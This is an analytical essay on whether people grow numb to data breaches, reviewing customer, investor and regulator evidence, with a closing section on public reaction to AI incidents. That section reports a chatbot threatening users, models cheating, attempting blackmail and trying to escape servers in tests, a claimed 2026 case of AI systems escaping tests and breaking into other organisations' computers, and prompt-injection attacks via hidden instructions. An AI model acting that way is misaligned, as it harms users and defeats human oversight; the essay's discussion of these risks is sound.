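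If this is right, a shortage of alternatives doesn't guarantee that people stay. Patients can't change their medical history the way they can change a card number, so they have good reason to react more strongly than shoppers. But people also visit hospitals less when their health improves, so the result depends heavily on how well the comparison group matches the patients. Ke and colleagues also found a shift towards a healthier lifestyle, including more gym visits. A data breach seems unlikely to cause that, so the result may reflect some other change in these people's lives.

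### The first breach and the next

Nearly all of these studies measure how long customers reacted to a single breach. Changes in spending typically seem to last two or three months, and in the Facebook case most of the gap in attitudes closed within six months. Breach fatigue would mean that the same customers react less to a second breach than they did to a comparable first one, and none of the studies tests this.

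Comparing results from different studies can't show whether customers have breach fatigue, because the studies measured different things. The retailer study measured total spending, which fell by 32 percent. The Zomato study measured how people paid, and found that digital payments fell by 9 percent relative to cash.

The three Indian breaches are a more promising test of fatigue because Agarwal and colleagues studied all of them, but they report a separate result for each company and don't follow customers from one breach to the next. The weaker reactions at the grocer and the bank could have many causes besides repetition. For example, avoiding a bank takes much more effort than paying for dinner in cash. Researchers might still be able to test for fatigue if the same people appear in the payment records for more than one of these companies.

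Schlackl and colleagues came closer by dividing the Facebook users according to whether they had experienced an earlier breach. They report that, on most attitudes, repeat victims reacted about as strongly as first-time victims or more strongly. For example, the sense of a broken agreement rose by 0.73 points among repeat victims and by 0.46 among first-time victims. Only first-time victims became significantly less inclined to keep using Facebook. Schlackl and colleagues conclude that fatigue does not dull people's feelings about a breach, but that repeat victims may have accepted that they won't leave.

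In the paper's text, 207 users had an earlier breach and 173 did not, but the results table has the two group sizes the other way round, so one must be wrong. If the table's labels are the mistake, the findings are reversed, and previously breached victims had the weaker feelings. Either way, the differences between the groups are small compared with their margins of error, so this test doesn't provide good evidence for or against fatigue.

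The people in each group may also have differed before any breach. Many users who reported no earlier breach had probably been affected by one without knowing, since the huge Equifax breach had become public only seven months before. Schlackl and colleagues, who reviewed 21 earlier articles on how people react to breaches, themselves say it is unclear how far users adapt after several breaches.

Chisam, Moffett and Martin (2025), in *Customer Privacy Journey*, also complain that most research takes isolated snapshots. They propose that customers carry exhaustion and cynicism from one breach into the next, which makes them respond less to it. Their evidence is a three-part survey about the breach the phone company AT&T announced in July 2024. Customers' willingness to recommend AT&T dropped sharply and then seemed to rebound, but their fatigue kept growing. This supports the warning that a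 company's recovery can hide lasting damage. The survey doesn't test the prediction about the next breach, though it might have been able to, since AT&T had disclosed another large leak in March 2024.

A direct test would compare how much victims of the same breach cut their spending, depending on whether they had lost data in an earlier one. If first-time victims cut their spending by 10 percent and otherwise similar repeat victims by only 4 percent, that would be good evidence of fatigue.

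Even this could mislead if both breaches happened at the same company. If the customers who care most about their data leave after the first breach, those who remain for the second cared less to begin with, so the average reaction shrinks even though nobody's attitude has changed. Bank records would reduce this problem, because a customer who leaves one shop usually keeps using the same card at others.

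## 2019 to 2025: whether investors' reactions really shrank

If most customers come back within a few months, investors have little reason to sell when a company announces a breach. Charoen and Khern-am-nuai (2024), in *Revisiting the (disappearing) cost of data breach disclosures*, argue that investors now react much less than they used to. When companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, had breaches between 2013 and 2021, their share prices still fell, but significantly less than in papers from the previous decade. They think this confirms that consumers have changed their view of breaches, and warn regulators not to rely on market pressure to make companies protect data.

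Share prices are only indirect evidence about consumers. Researchers also disagree about whether investors themselves changed. Other researchers have found that investors' reactions were always small, that they rose and fell, or that they show no pattern over time.

### Small losses, then and now

Richardson, Smith and Watson (2019), in *Much Ado about Nothing*, found that breached companies lost less than 0.3 percent of their value on average in the days around the disclosure. Islam and Walter, in *Are Shareholders Indifferent To Data Breaches?*, describe a study of 92 large breaches between 2015 and 2020, most of which had little or no effect on the share price. The exceptions were companies such as Equifax and Capital One, where the breach exposed both financial and identifying information central to the business. Ford (2023) found only weak evidence of a loss across 45 breaches at listed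 companies in the UK and the rest of Europe.

None of this shows a decline, because the losses were already small in the mid-2000s. Tanimura and Wehrly's average for 2000 to 2007 was 0.23 percent, about as low as the figure from Richardson and colleagues. The large losses after thefts of customer data come from two early samples, one of 11 breaches and one of four. A comparison that starts with those samples will show a steep fall, but by 2005 investors' reactions were already too small to shrink much further.

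### Comparing a new sample with old papers

Charoen and Khern-am-nuai compare their results with earlier ones from other researchers, who studied different companies and used a different method.

Company size alone could make investors' reactions appear to shrink. If a breach costs $300 million in legal fees, notification letters and lost sales, that is 3 percent of the value of a $10 billion company but only 0.3 percent of the value of a $100 billion one. A sample from the S&P 500 contains many companies of the larger size. Gatzlaff and McCullough had already found smaller losses at large firms in the mid-2000s, so a study limited to large firms should show a weaker reaction even if investors hadn't changed.

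The way a study estimates a share's normal return can also noticeably change a small average loss. Many early studies predicted that return from the market alone. Charoen and Khern-am-nuai used a three-factor model, which also allows for differences in performance between small and large companies and between cheap and expensive shares. In the preprint *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues measured 167 incidents both with the three-factor model and with no allowance for market movements. The average loss over three days was 0.74 percent with the model and 0.89 percent without it. The difference of 0.15 percentage points is half the loss that Richardson and colleagues report as an upper limit.

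A few extreme cases can also decide a study's result. *The Effect of Data Breaches on Share Prices* (McGarry, 2022) found a statistically significant average loss after breaches disclosed between January 2007 and September 2020, but a handful of breaches heavily influenced that average. In a sample of 92, one share falling 30 percent adds a third of a percentage point to the average loss. A study's result may therefore depend more on whether its dates include the 2017 Equifax breach than on any change in investors' attitudes.

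Comparing newer and older studies, as Charoen and Khern-am-nuai do, can also make investors' reactions appear to have grown. Acquisti and colleagues found a loss of 0.58 percent over two days for 2000 to 2006, while Maréchal and colleagues put the average loss from a data breach at 1.3 percent over three days. It would be just as unsafe to conclude from these figures that the reaction had roughly doubled, because Maréchal and colleagues took their incidents from newswire headlines and so probably collected breaches that were more newsworthy than average.

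### Looking for a trend within one sample

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring early and late incidents in the same way. Maréchal and colleagues started with 106,248 headlines a financial news service had tagged as cybercrime. They used keywords, a language model and manual checks to find the first reports of real incidents, then dropped very small companies and those without usable share data. This left 167 incidents at 73 North American firms between 2012 and 2022.

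They then estimated the average reaction for each year and found no steady rise or fall. One estimation method gives the largest losses at the end of the period, 1.8 percent in 2021 and 1.7 percent in 2022. A second method estimates all the firms' returns together but could use only 126 of the incidents. It gives the largest losses for 2016 and 2018 and a loss of 0.2 percent for 2022.

This is decent evidence against a collapse in investors' reactions, but it can't rule out a moderate decline. Because there are so few incidents a year, the standard errors of the yearly estimates range from about 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points, so an average loss of about 0.8 percent could have halved over the decade without showing up in them. The yearly estimates also combine data breaches with ransomware, software flaws and hijacked Twitter accounts.

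Other studies did find changes over time. According to *Regulation of data breach publication*, McShane and Nguyen (2020) found that share prices reacted more and more negatively to cyberattacks from 2007 to 2013, then less and less negatively, and sometimes even positively. In *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025) studied 776 incidents at US-listed firms between 2012 and 2022. They found stronger reactions after the 2015 theft of files from the US Office of Personnel Management than before it. In a separate comparison, they found stronger reactions before the COVID-19 pandemic than in the pandemic era.

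Together with the earlier studies, these give a confusing picture:

| Study | Period | Change in the reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Cavusoglu and colleagues | 1996–2001 | Stronger for more recent incidents |
| Yayla and Hu | 1994–2006 | Weaker from 2001 |
| Gordon and colleagues | Before and after September 2001 | Weaker afterwards |
| Gatzlaff and McCullough | 2004–2006 | More significant towards the end |
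| McShane and Nguyen | 2007 onwards | Stronger until 2013, then weaker |
| Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali | 2012–2022 | Stronger after 2015, weaker in the pandemic era |
| Maréchal and colleagues | 2012–2022 | No pattern |

The table shows no steady decline in investors' reactions, though simple fatigue should have produced one as breaches accumulated almost every year. Habituation can also reverse when a stronger stimulus arrives, and the theft of 21.5 million background files might have been one. But McShane and Nguyen found that the reaction weakened after 2013, while Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found that it strengthened after 2015. The samples differ, so both findings may be right for their own incidents, but they can't both describe how investors in general came to feel about breaches. Only Gatzlaff and McCullough limited their study to data breaches.

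Pooling many studies doesn't solve the problem. Across 63 event studies covering 20,936 announcements, the average loss is significant, and its size is related to when the breach happened, the type of breach, the country and the size of the company. *Stock market reactions to favorable and unfavorable information security events*, a systematic review, likewise found that the reaction depends on time, industry, type of breach and firm size. An effect of the date could therefore come from changes in which companies and breaches researchers studied.

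### When 300 breaches count as 43

Maréchal and colleagues also question whether the average losses in this literature are statistically significant. The usual test treats each incident as independent evidence. If breached companies' shares tend to move together for reasons unrelated to the breaches, a large sample provides less evidence than its size suggests.

Take 300 incidents with an average abnormal return of −0.89 percent and a standard deviation of 5 percent. If they are independent, the standard error of the average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of incidents:

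5 / √300 = 0.29

The average loss is about 3.1 times its standard error, a ratio called the t-value. Researchers usually treat a t-value above about 2 as statistically significant, so 3.1 looks convincing.

Now suppose the average correlation between any two of the abnormal returns is 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they move in perfect step. The standard error has to grow by a factor that depends on the number of incidents, n, and the average correlation, r:

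√(1 + (n − 1) × r) = √(1 + 299 × 0.02) = 2.64

With a correlation of 0.02 between each pair of incidents, the standard error rises from 0.29 to 0.76 and the t-value drops to about 1.2, which chance could easily produce. That correlation is tiny for any one pair, but 300 incidents make 44,850 pairs, so the sample contains about as much information as 43 independent incidents would.

Some correlation is likely because many breached firms are in the same industries. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) found that a successful attack also lowers the share prices of other companies in the target's industry.

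In the preprint, though, correlation explains only part of the loss of significance, as it averaged just 0.012. For the 126 incidents that could go through every test, the three-factor model gave a t-value of 2.6 in absolute value before any adjustment. Adjusting for correlation lowered it to 2.1, which is still significant by the usual standard. It lost significance only when the test also allowed for shares becoming more volatile around an incident, which lowered it to 1.2.

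The correction for correlation may also be too severe. It makes most sense when one piece of news affects many companies on the same day. There is little reason to expect correlation between two breaches three years apart, and these incidents were spread over almost nine years. Neither correction changes the average loss, which remains about 0.8 percent. They only change how sure we can be that it isn't zero.

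On the question of fatigue, these corrections mainly weaken the older evidence. According to Maréchal and colleagues, Gordon and colleagues made neither adjustment when they reported a significant drop in losses after 2001. If the estimated losses before and after 2001 were less certain than they seemed, the difference between them was also less certain.

Data breaches are the only type of incident for which Maréchal and colleagues find a significant loss. Their first estimate, 1.3 percent, is significant only at the lenient 10 percent level, while their second estimation method gives 1.2 percent, which is significant at the usual 5 percent level. The average loss was $1.9 billion but the median was only $105 million, so a few giant companies account for most of the total loss.

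The preprint's abstract also gives an average loss of 5.2 percent for health companies. This figure is less reliable, because it isn't significant in the model the preprint reports and, judging by the total and average dollar losses, it comes from only about ten incidents. The second method attributes an extra loss of 7.1 percent to data breaches at health companies, but that result is also significant only at the 10 percent level. Investors may well fear leaks of medical records more than other leaks, for the same reasons patients do, but ten incidents are too few to show how much more.

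### Announcing a breach on a busy day

A company can make the reaction to its breach look smaller by choosing when to announce it. US state deadlines leave 30 to 90 days for this, according to Technical University of Munich's *Companies report data leaks on heavy news days* (2022). That article is based on *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, in which Foerderer and Schuetz (2022) examined more than 8,000 data leaks between 2008 and 2018 and used the Wall Street Journal to measure how much other news there was each day.

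Foerderer and Schuetz looked at predictable news, such as other firms' quarterly results, because companies can't plan announcements around surprises like earthquakes. On days when the expected amount of news was one standard deviation higher than usual, companies announced 4.44 percent more breaches. The pattern was stronger for severe breaches and for those caused by the company's own failings, as we would expect if companies were deliberately choosing busy news days.

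Companies lost much less market value when they chose a busier news day to disclose a breach. The median loss was $347 million on a day with an average amount of other news, and $85 million on a day with one standard deviation more.

This is the best stock-market evidence for divided attention. If investors had grown numb to breaches, they should react weakly on quiet days too. Similarly, Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found that shares fell further when influential outlets such as the Financial Times or CNN carried the story. Some of that difference may arise because big outlets choose the worst incidents, but this objection applies less easily to the evidence based on when other companies report their results.

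Companies do seem to hide some breaches behind other news, but probably too few to explain why earlier studies disagreed. Foerderer and Schuetz suggest that this strategic timing may be the reason, yet by their own figures it changes the average loss only slightly. If half of all days were ordinary and half were busy, and companies announced 100 breaches on each kind of day without strategic timing, the average loss would be $216 million, using the two median losses as typical values. With 4.44 percent more breaches on the busy days, it would be about $213 million.

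The amount of news could matter more than deliberate timing. If investors have more to read every year, each breach would get less of their attention, and the average loss could shrink even if no company timed its disclosure and no investor grew tired of breaches. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### A second breach at the same company

The studies of customers could not follow the same people from one breach to the next, but studies of share prices can at least follow the same company. In *The Impact Of Repeated Data Breach Events On Organisations' Market Value*, Schatz and Bashroush searched the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse list for businesses with more than one breach. After they removed unlisted companies, unsuitable types of breach and cases where other news could have affected the share price, 25 companies remained, each with two breaches between 2005 and 2013.

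The average share lost 2.38 percent over five days around the earlier breach, but 0.16 percent around the later one. On the face of it, investors reacted much less the second time, as we would expect if they had become fatigued.

Much of the apparent shrinkage in investors' reactions comes from one company. Shares in the hotel group Wyndham fell 22 percent around its first breach, in February 2009, during the financial crisis. Without Wyndham, the average loss at the earlier breach was 1.55 percent. In a test that limits the influence of such extreme values, the difference between the earlier and later breaches was not quite significant (p = 0.074). The number of companies whose shares fell also changed only slightly, from 18 of 25 around the earlier breach to 16 around the later one.

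The breaches in each pair were not necessarily comparable either. They were about three months to almost seven years apart, and the researchers did not match them by size or kind of data. The earlier breach in the sample was not always the company's first. Schatz and Bashroush see only weak evidence that the market reacts differently to a later breach.

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali report an effect in the same direction in a much larger sample. Companies hit by their first cyberattack lost more than companies that had been attacked before. The average loss across all attacks was $309 million on the day of the news.

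Even if share prices do fall less after later breaches, fatigue may not be the cause. One alternative is that investors learn from the first breach that a company's security is poor, and the share price drops to reflect the chance of further trouble. Part of the bad news is then already in the price when the second breach comes. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali prefer another explanation, that companies win back investors' confidence by changing their managers and policies after the first attack. Both explanations concern what investors know about one company. Fatigue would also make investors react less to a first breach at a company they had no reason to doubt, and neither study tests that.

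### Whether investors are paying attention

Trading and search records suggest that investors do notice breaches. In *Cyber-attacks and stock market activity*, Tosun (2021) studied the first announcements of 58 hacks and similar security failures at large American companies between 2004 and 2019, comparing each company with similar ones that had not suffered a breach. On the day of the news, trading in the breached companies' shares rose because more investors were selling, and Google searches for the companies increased. Prices fell significantly relative to the other companies only on the following day, and the reaction was short-lived. Tosun doesn't compare early breaches with later ones, so investors' interest may still have declined over the period.

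Investors also react more strongly to some breaches than to others. Kamiya and colleagues found that when attackers took personal financial information, shareholders lost much more than the attack's direct costs. They also found that the extra loss was greater when the attack did more harm to the company's sales growth, which suggests that investors were worried about its reputation. *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, found little effect when no consumer financial information was involved. Tanimura and Wehrly had found no such extra loss for customer data leaked between 2000 and 2007, so comparing their result with that of Kamiya and colleagues suggests, if anything, a stronger reaction in more recent years.

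Many investors apparently ignore breaches because they expect them to cost little. The research analysts and investors McGarry interviewed regarded breaches as immaterial. They did not believe that customers change their behaviour after a breach, or that the costs matter to a financially sound company. This supports the view that investors learned that breaches cost little, rather than grew numb to them, although numb investors might give the same reasons afterwards. Companies have made similar calculations. Richardson quotes Sony's head of information security, who said he would not spend $10 million "to avoid a possible $1 million loss."

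Whether investors are right to react so little depends on what happens after the first few days. Lending, Minnick and Schorno (2018), as summarized by Maréchal and colleagues, found that breached companies' shares had abnormal returns of −3.5 percent over a year. They also found that banks lost deposits after a breach and other companies lost sales. If these results hold, investors' first reaction was too small, which fits numbness better than learning. Tosun, however, found no significant change in companies' performance in the five years after a breach, though the companies did change their research spending, dividends and chief executives' pay. Abnormal returns are also much harder to measure over a year than over three days, and this problem applies to the similar result from Morse and colleagues too.

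The share-price evidence is strong enough to say that the average breach now costs shareholders little, probably around 1 percent of share value or less, and that a few breaches cost them far more. It doesn't establish that the average loss has fallen. The drop that Charoen and Khern-am-nuai report could come from studying larger companies with a different method, and researchers who measured early and late incidents alike disagree about whether losses shrank or grew. If investors did become calmer, their comments about breaches suggest that they were estimating the cost, but it is still uncertain whether they estimate it correctly.

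## 2022 to 2025: breaches that still drew a strong reaction

Although the average loss is low, people took a few breaches very seriously. In 2022, two breaches led Australia's parliament to raise its privacy penalties more than twentyfold. This was nearly two decades after California's disclosure law took effect, and such reactions should have died out by then if customers and officials simply became more numb with every breach. Some companies have also lost enough customers after a breach for the loss to show up in their accounts, and the clearest count comes from a British case in 2015.

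### TalkTalk's lost customers

After hackers attacked the telecoms company TalkTalk in October 2015, its chief executive, Dido Harding, warned 4 million customers on television and radio that their financial data was at risk. The hackers turned out to have taken limited data from about 157,000 people, according to *TalkTalk lost more than 100,000 customers after cyber attack* (Sandle, 2016). TalkTalk lost 101,000 customers in the last three months of 2015 and attributed 95,000 of those losses to the attack, according to *TalkTalk loses 101,000 customers in wake of cyber attack* (Digital TV Europe, 2016).

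The 101,000 were nearly 3 percent of its subscribers. This is a real loss, though far below the share of shoppers who tell pollsters they would avoid a breached company. The Home Depot study could not have reliably detected a loss this small.

TalkTalk's loss of 95,000 customers was partly due to fewer people joining, because the company had shut its online sales after the attack, as The Drum's *Cyber attack on TalkTalk racks up £60m in damages* (2016) explains. If a company normally gains and loses 100,000 customers a quarter, halving the number who join would leave it 50,000 customers down even if no more people left than usual.

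TalkTalk had also had two similar incidents before, and had been slow to confirm one of them. ISPreview's *UK ISP TalkTalk Confirm Loss of 101,000 Subscribers After Cyber-Attack* (2016) suggests the damage might have been smaller without these earlier incidents. If so, repetition made customers less patient, which is the opposite of fatigue. But this is a journalist's judgement, and to test it we would need to know how many customers left after the earlier incidents.

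Leaving was not especially easy, because TalkTalk waived its exit fees only for customers who had lost money through the attack. The Open University thinks this policy angered customers further. The reaction still faded about as quickly as in the spending studies. Harding described a big dip in early November and a business "very much back to normal" by the new year.

### Optus and Medibank

In September 2022 the Australian phone company Optus revealed that hackers had accessed data on as many as 9.8 million current and former customers, equal to over a third of the country's population. Bloomberg reported that about 2.8 million of them had details of their passports, driving licences or government medical cards taken. Three weeks later the health insurer Medibank disclosed an attack in which hackers took data on 9.7 million current and former customers, including health claims.

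By November Optus had lost 10,000 customers, according to Light Reading, or about 0.1 percent of its 10.3 million mobile subscribers. More people may have left, because new customers can offset departures in the total. Condie reports in *Telstra Attracts Tens of Thousands of New Users After Optus Outage* that Telstra, a rival of Optus, gained tens of thousands of mobile users after an Optus network failure in 2023, and that Telstra's chief executive said the breach had brought a similar increase.

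The departures did not last. *Business Update For The Third Quarter And Nine Months* (2023), from Optus's parent company Singtel, describes high churn immediately after the attack, a significant improvement later in the quarter and then a return to growth. Optus (2023) reported 425,000 more mobile subscribers for the year to March 2023 and called this a good recovery. However, the growth came mainly from prepaid services, which benefited from the return of international travellers, and sales to tourists don't show that existing customers had forgiven Optus.

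Medibank lost 13,000 customers between October and December, Reuters reported. But Medibank's *2023 half year results* (2023) show a net gain of about 1,700 policyholders for the six months from July. If the two figures count the same thing, Medibank must have gained about 14,700 in the three months before the breach:

1,700 + 13,000 = 14,700

If it had kept growing at that pace, it would have ended the year with nearly 28,000 more policyholders than it did. That difference is about 1.5 percent of the total and twice the loss reported in the headlines.

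Medibank was growing again by February. Over 2023, the number of policyholders fell by 0.3 percent at the Medibank brand and rose by 3.4 percent at its sister brand, ahm, according to Medibank (2024). Some customers may have been avoiding the Medibank name, but the company also reports that people were switching insurers because of the cost of living. Medibank (2023) put the cost of the attack at A$46.4 million for the year to June, when it made a net profit of A$511.1 million.

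Customers who stayed may still have been upset. ARN reported that complaints about Optus to the industry's ombudsman rose from 4,627 in the September quarter to 6,436 in the next. Fortune (2023) reported that 100,000 people had joined a class action against the company by April 2023. That was ten times the number of customers Optus had lost by the previous November. Joining a lawsuit is easy and may bring some money, while changing provider takes effort and doesn't get the data back.

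### A new law within three months

Politicians reacted much more strongly than customers. The government introduced a bill in October to raise the penalties for serious or repeated privacy breaches, and parliament passed it on November 28, about two months after the Optus news. *New Privacy Enforcement Act Commences in Australia* (Abbott and Pulham, 2022) explains that the maximum penalty for a company rose from A$2.22 million to A$50 million or three times the benefit the company gained, whichever is higher. If a court can't work out the benefit, it can use 30 percent of the company's adjusted turnover instead. The new limits took effect on December 13, according to Bright Law's *Increased privacy breach penalties* (2022).

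The Australian government was already reviewing the Privacy Act when the breaches happened, so ministers had proposals ready. The government brought part of that work forward because of recent breaches, "especially the Optus data breach", according to the parliamentary library's briefing on the Parliament of Australia's *Privacy Legislation Amendment (Enforcement and Other Measures) Bill 2022* (2022).

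The size of the Optus breach helps to explain the speed of the response. It reached a third of the population, so it affected voters in every constituency, and it also created work for governments. Queensland alone had to replace more than 178,000 driving licences, according to the Queensland Government's *Optus data breach*.

### 23andMe and the rush to delete

The genetic testing company 23andMe disclosed a breach in October 2023. Hackers had got into about 14,000 accounts using passwords stolen from other websites. They then used a feature that connects genetic relatives to copy data on nearly 7 million people, mostly details of ancestry and family rather than raw DNA. People can't change their ancestry, and information about one customer also reveals something about relatives who never took a test.

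In 2024 the company agreed to pay $30 million to settle victims' lawsuits. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, after its value had fallen from a peak of $6 billion to about $50 million, according to ElevenFlo.

The breach probably made it harder for 23andMe to sell tests and raise money, but the company was already in serious trouble. It had lost $312 million in the year to March 2023, and by the time the breach became public, its shares had fallen more than 90 percent from their peak. The Wall Street Journal's *23andMe Customers Scramble to Delete Data, Seek Assurances After Bankruptcy* points to inflation and the difficulty of turning DNA data into medicines. The settlement was about a seventh of the company's debts, which KQED reports were nearly $215 million.

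Customers reacted most visibly after the company filed for bankruptcy. A judge ruled that the company could sell their data (Fortune, 2025), and California's attorney general reminded residents that they could have it deleted. The interim chief executive later told a Senate committee that 1.9 million users had deleted their data, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That is about 13 percent of the company's 15 million customers. Others reportedly tried but had trouble with the process.

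Edelman had predicted no fatigue after a theft of genetic data. The deletions show that many customers cared about their genetic data, but most apparently deleted their accounts because of the sale. Deleting an account could not recover data that hackers had already copied, but it could keep the rest from a new owner. It was also free, and the sale gave people a deadline. This fits the idea that people act when they can see something useful to do. We would need a count of deletions from the autumn of 2023 to know how many customers the theft itself had alarmed.

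### Whether breach fatigue is a myth

Some writers have concluded that customers never grew tired of breaches. Security Magazine's *Dispelling the Dangerous Myth of Data Breach Fatigue*, from the mid-2010s, cites an Experian survey in which one in five people notified of a breach stopped doing business with the company responsible. The article also directs readers to Experian's breach services. Experian also paid for the 2014 Ponemon survey, in which 32 percent did nothing after a notice, so its surveys include evidence for both sides.

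The one-in-five figure is hard to believe in any case. At Optus it would have meant about 2 million customers leaving, but the number of mobile subscribers was flat in the quarter after the attack, according to POEMS, a Singapore stockbroker. RAND's larger survey found that 11 percent had stopped dealing with the breached company, and even that is several times the share of customers that TalkTalk lost.

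Edelman argues that the usual definition of breach fatigue is too narrow because it focuses mainly on consumers, while a company also depends on regulators, shareholders, employees and commercial partners. If any of these groups still loses trust after a breach, the company can't assume that nobody cares.

This is sound advice for a company, but it doesn't show that customers react as strongly as they used to. Customers can grow less responsive while regulators become stricter. The first may even encourage the second, because officials have more reason to punish a company themselves if few people leave after a breach. Charoen and Khern-am-nuai recommend roughly this approach. In Australia, politicians raised the penalties at a time when Optus had lost about one customer in a thousand.

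The argument also covers business partners, but these cases contain little evidence about them. Regulators and courts leave better records.

### Whether regulators became stricter

The UK's Information Commissioner fined TalkTalk £400,000 in 2016 over a breach that affected about 157,000 people. In 2025, the Commissioner fined 23andMe £2.31 million, nearly six times as much, over a breach that affected about 156,000 British customers.

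A change in the law between the two breaches raised the maximum fine from £500,000 to at least £17.5 million. TalkTalk's fine was therefore 80 percent of the maximum and 23andMe's at most 13 percent, even though genetic data is more sensitive. The Commissioner may have been more lenient with 23andMe because it was bankrupt. Either way, the larger fine reflects the new law more than how strongly the regulator reacted to the breach.

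Australia's higher penalty limits have taken longer to matter. Its first civil penalty under the Privacy Act came in October 2025, when a court ordered the pathology company Australian Clinical Labs to pay A$5.8 million over a 2022 breach affecting 223,000 people, according to Bird & Bird's *Australia’s Privacy Commissioner wins its first civil penalty proceeding under Privacy Act*. The court applied the old maximum of A$2.22 million separately to several failures, including poor security and late notification. The company notified the regulator about three weeks late, when it could have done so within two or three days, according to the law firm Hamilton Locke.

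The Commissioner sued Optus only in August 2025, and the court will not hear the case before 2027, according to Mondaq's *Data Privacy And Information Security*. An official investigation can continue for years after the public loses interest, so a large penalty in 2026 is poor evidence of how people felt about breaches that year.

Regulators seem to judge breaches more by fault than by size. In 2026 Australia's banking regulator and Bendigo Bank jointly proposed a penalty of A$8 million after a hacker got into about 257 accounts. Information Age's *Bendigo Bank cops $8m cyber penalty* reports that 1,598 accounts had the password "123456". The broker FIIG had to pay A$2.5 million over a breach affecting about 18,000 clients, according to iTnews' *FIIG penalised $2.5m for cyber security failures*. But the Privacy Commissioner declined to open a full investigation of the airline Qantas, whose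 2025 breach affected more than 5 million Australians. According to Information Age's *Qantas goes unpunished for staggering data breach*, she found that the evidence did not point to a breach of the law. These decisions give little sign that regulators are becoming either numb to breaches or steadily more severe.

Breach notification requirements have spread from California to the other states, Europe and Australia, and lawmakers rarely repeal them. The rules can therefore get stricter every decade even if each new breach alarms lawmakers less than the last.

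### New breaches or worse ones

Habituation and learning could each explain these strong reactions, and the four cases are hard to use as a test because they differed from a routine breach in several ways at once:

| Company | Data at stake | Way out for customers | Complaints about handling | Measured reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TalkTalk | Some bank account numbers | Rival providers, often with an exit fee | Slow to confirm an earlier incident | Nearly 3% fewer customers in a quarter |
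| Optus | Passport, licence and medical card details | Rival networks | Poor communication | About 0.1% of customers lost by November |
| Medibank | Health claims | Rival insurers | Customers still uninformed a month later | About 0.7% of policyholders lost in a quarter |
| 23andMe | Ancestry and family details | Deleting their data | Trouble with deletion | About 13% had deleted their data by mid-2025 |

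Optus's breach was the first of its size in Australia and exposed documents that are tedious to replace. Commentators called the company's communication inadequate, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*. Customers could easily move to a rival, yet Optus had the smallest measured loss of customers. Novelty and outrage evidently don't lead directly to customers leaving, although the Optus figure covers only the first weeks.

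The Medibank attack can be roughly compared with the Optus attack, which came three weeks earlier and affected about as many people. Australians had just heard similar news, yet Medibank lost a larger share of its customers than Optus did. This doesn't fit easily with simple fatigue, which would predict a weaker reaction to the second breach. Habituation could still be consistent with the result if people responded to the exposure of health records as a new stimulus. An insurer's customers may also differ from a phone company's.

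The difference in harm is at least as good an explanation. A person claiming to be the Optus hacker said he had deleted the data, though nobody could confirm that he had. Medibank's attackers published customers' medical details online, including records of abortions. People had good reason to take the Medibank breach more seriously, whether or not the Optus breach had dulled their reaction to breaches in general.

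A 2024 breach might have helped separate the two explanations. Hackers took personal and health information on about 12.9 million people from MediSecure, an electronic prescription service, according to NDTV's *Australia Suffers Another Data Hack As OpenAI Agent Gains Access*. Australians had already seen breaches of similar scale and with similar data at Optus and Medibank, but the possible harm was still serious. The public reaction should have been weaker than in 2022 if people had grown used to breaches, and similar if they were responding to harm. As with Equifax, we can't use customer losses to determine which happened, because most patients had never chosen MediSecure.

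## 2023 to 2026: how people reacted to one AI incident after another

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, and it threatened some users. Many readers found the published conversations alarming. By August 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen was posting "FREE SYDNEY", and fans had set the chatbot's outbursts to music. The essayist Gwern argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that this change from alarm to joke shows why a warning shot is unlikely to make people act.

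Before the summer of 2026, other writers argued that people were already used to AI incidents or soon would be. Then several companies disclosed that their AI systems had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers, so we can compare these writers' expectations with what followed.

### Why people might shrug

Gwern argues that a warning shot, by definition, can't do serious harm, or it would simply be a disaster. People who already fear AI will therefore see a narrow escape, while others will see a small bug that the developers soon fixed. Early failures are also likely to look clumsy. Sydney's threat to report users to the police was funny because it couldn't do so. Gwern expected that people would no longer care by the time a later model from Meta produced similar text.

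That would be a decline from one incident to the next, not just interest in Sydney fading. But Gwern doesn't measure either reaction, and people may have learned from Sydney rather than grown numb. Sydney never carried out a threat, so they had little reason to worry about similar threats from a second chatbot. Gwern fears that people will keep applying this lesson to AI systems capable of real harm.

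Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* (2025), she describes a hypothetical disaster in which an AI system in charge of intensive-care equipment kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and a victim's family suspects murder. Much of the public has lost interest by the time investigators find the cause, and people worry less about the next incident because they have heard similar news before.

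Only that last step is habituation. At the earlier steps, people don't react because they don't know what happened. Elmore thinks a warning shot can work if people know in advance what such an event would mean, recognise it quickly and see what to do next.

*Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists AI models that cheated, attempted blackmail or tried to escape from their servers in laboratory tests. It describes the world's response as "a collective shrug". One reason it gives is that the models did this in the least worrying way possible, in contrived tests and only some of the time. It predicts that when AI systems try a little harder to escape, "it won't be news".

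The security researcher Johann Rehberger is more concerned about companies than the public. Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* summarizes his argument. Rehberger borrows the term "normalization of deviance" from Diane Vaughan, who coined it for organisations that get away with ignoring safety rules until ignoring them becomes normal. It is one of the explanations for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rehberger argues that companies let AI systems act on text from strangers, which may contain an attacker's hidden instructions, and gradually drop the human checks because this usually goes well. Unlike fatigue, this carelessness grows when nothing goes wrong, so a company can develop it without ever having had an incident.

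An optimist could reply that most people have never paid attention to AI incidents, so they haven't grown numb to them. In that case, even a minor incident helps by getting their attention. Job losses might also turn voters against AI without any disaster. And politicians who believed that AI could kill them too would have an unusually strong reason to act early, as governments did with nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one. But politicians would be hard to convince, since abstract arguments frighten few people.

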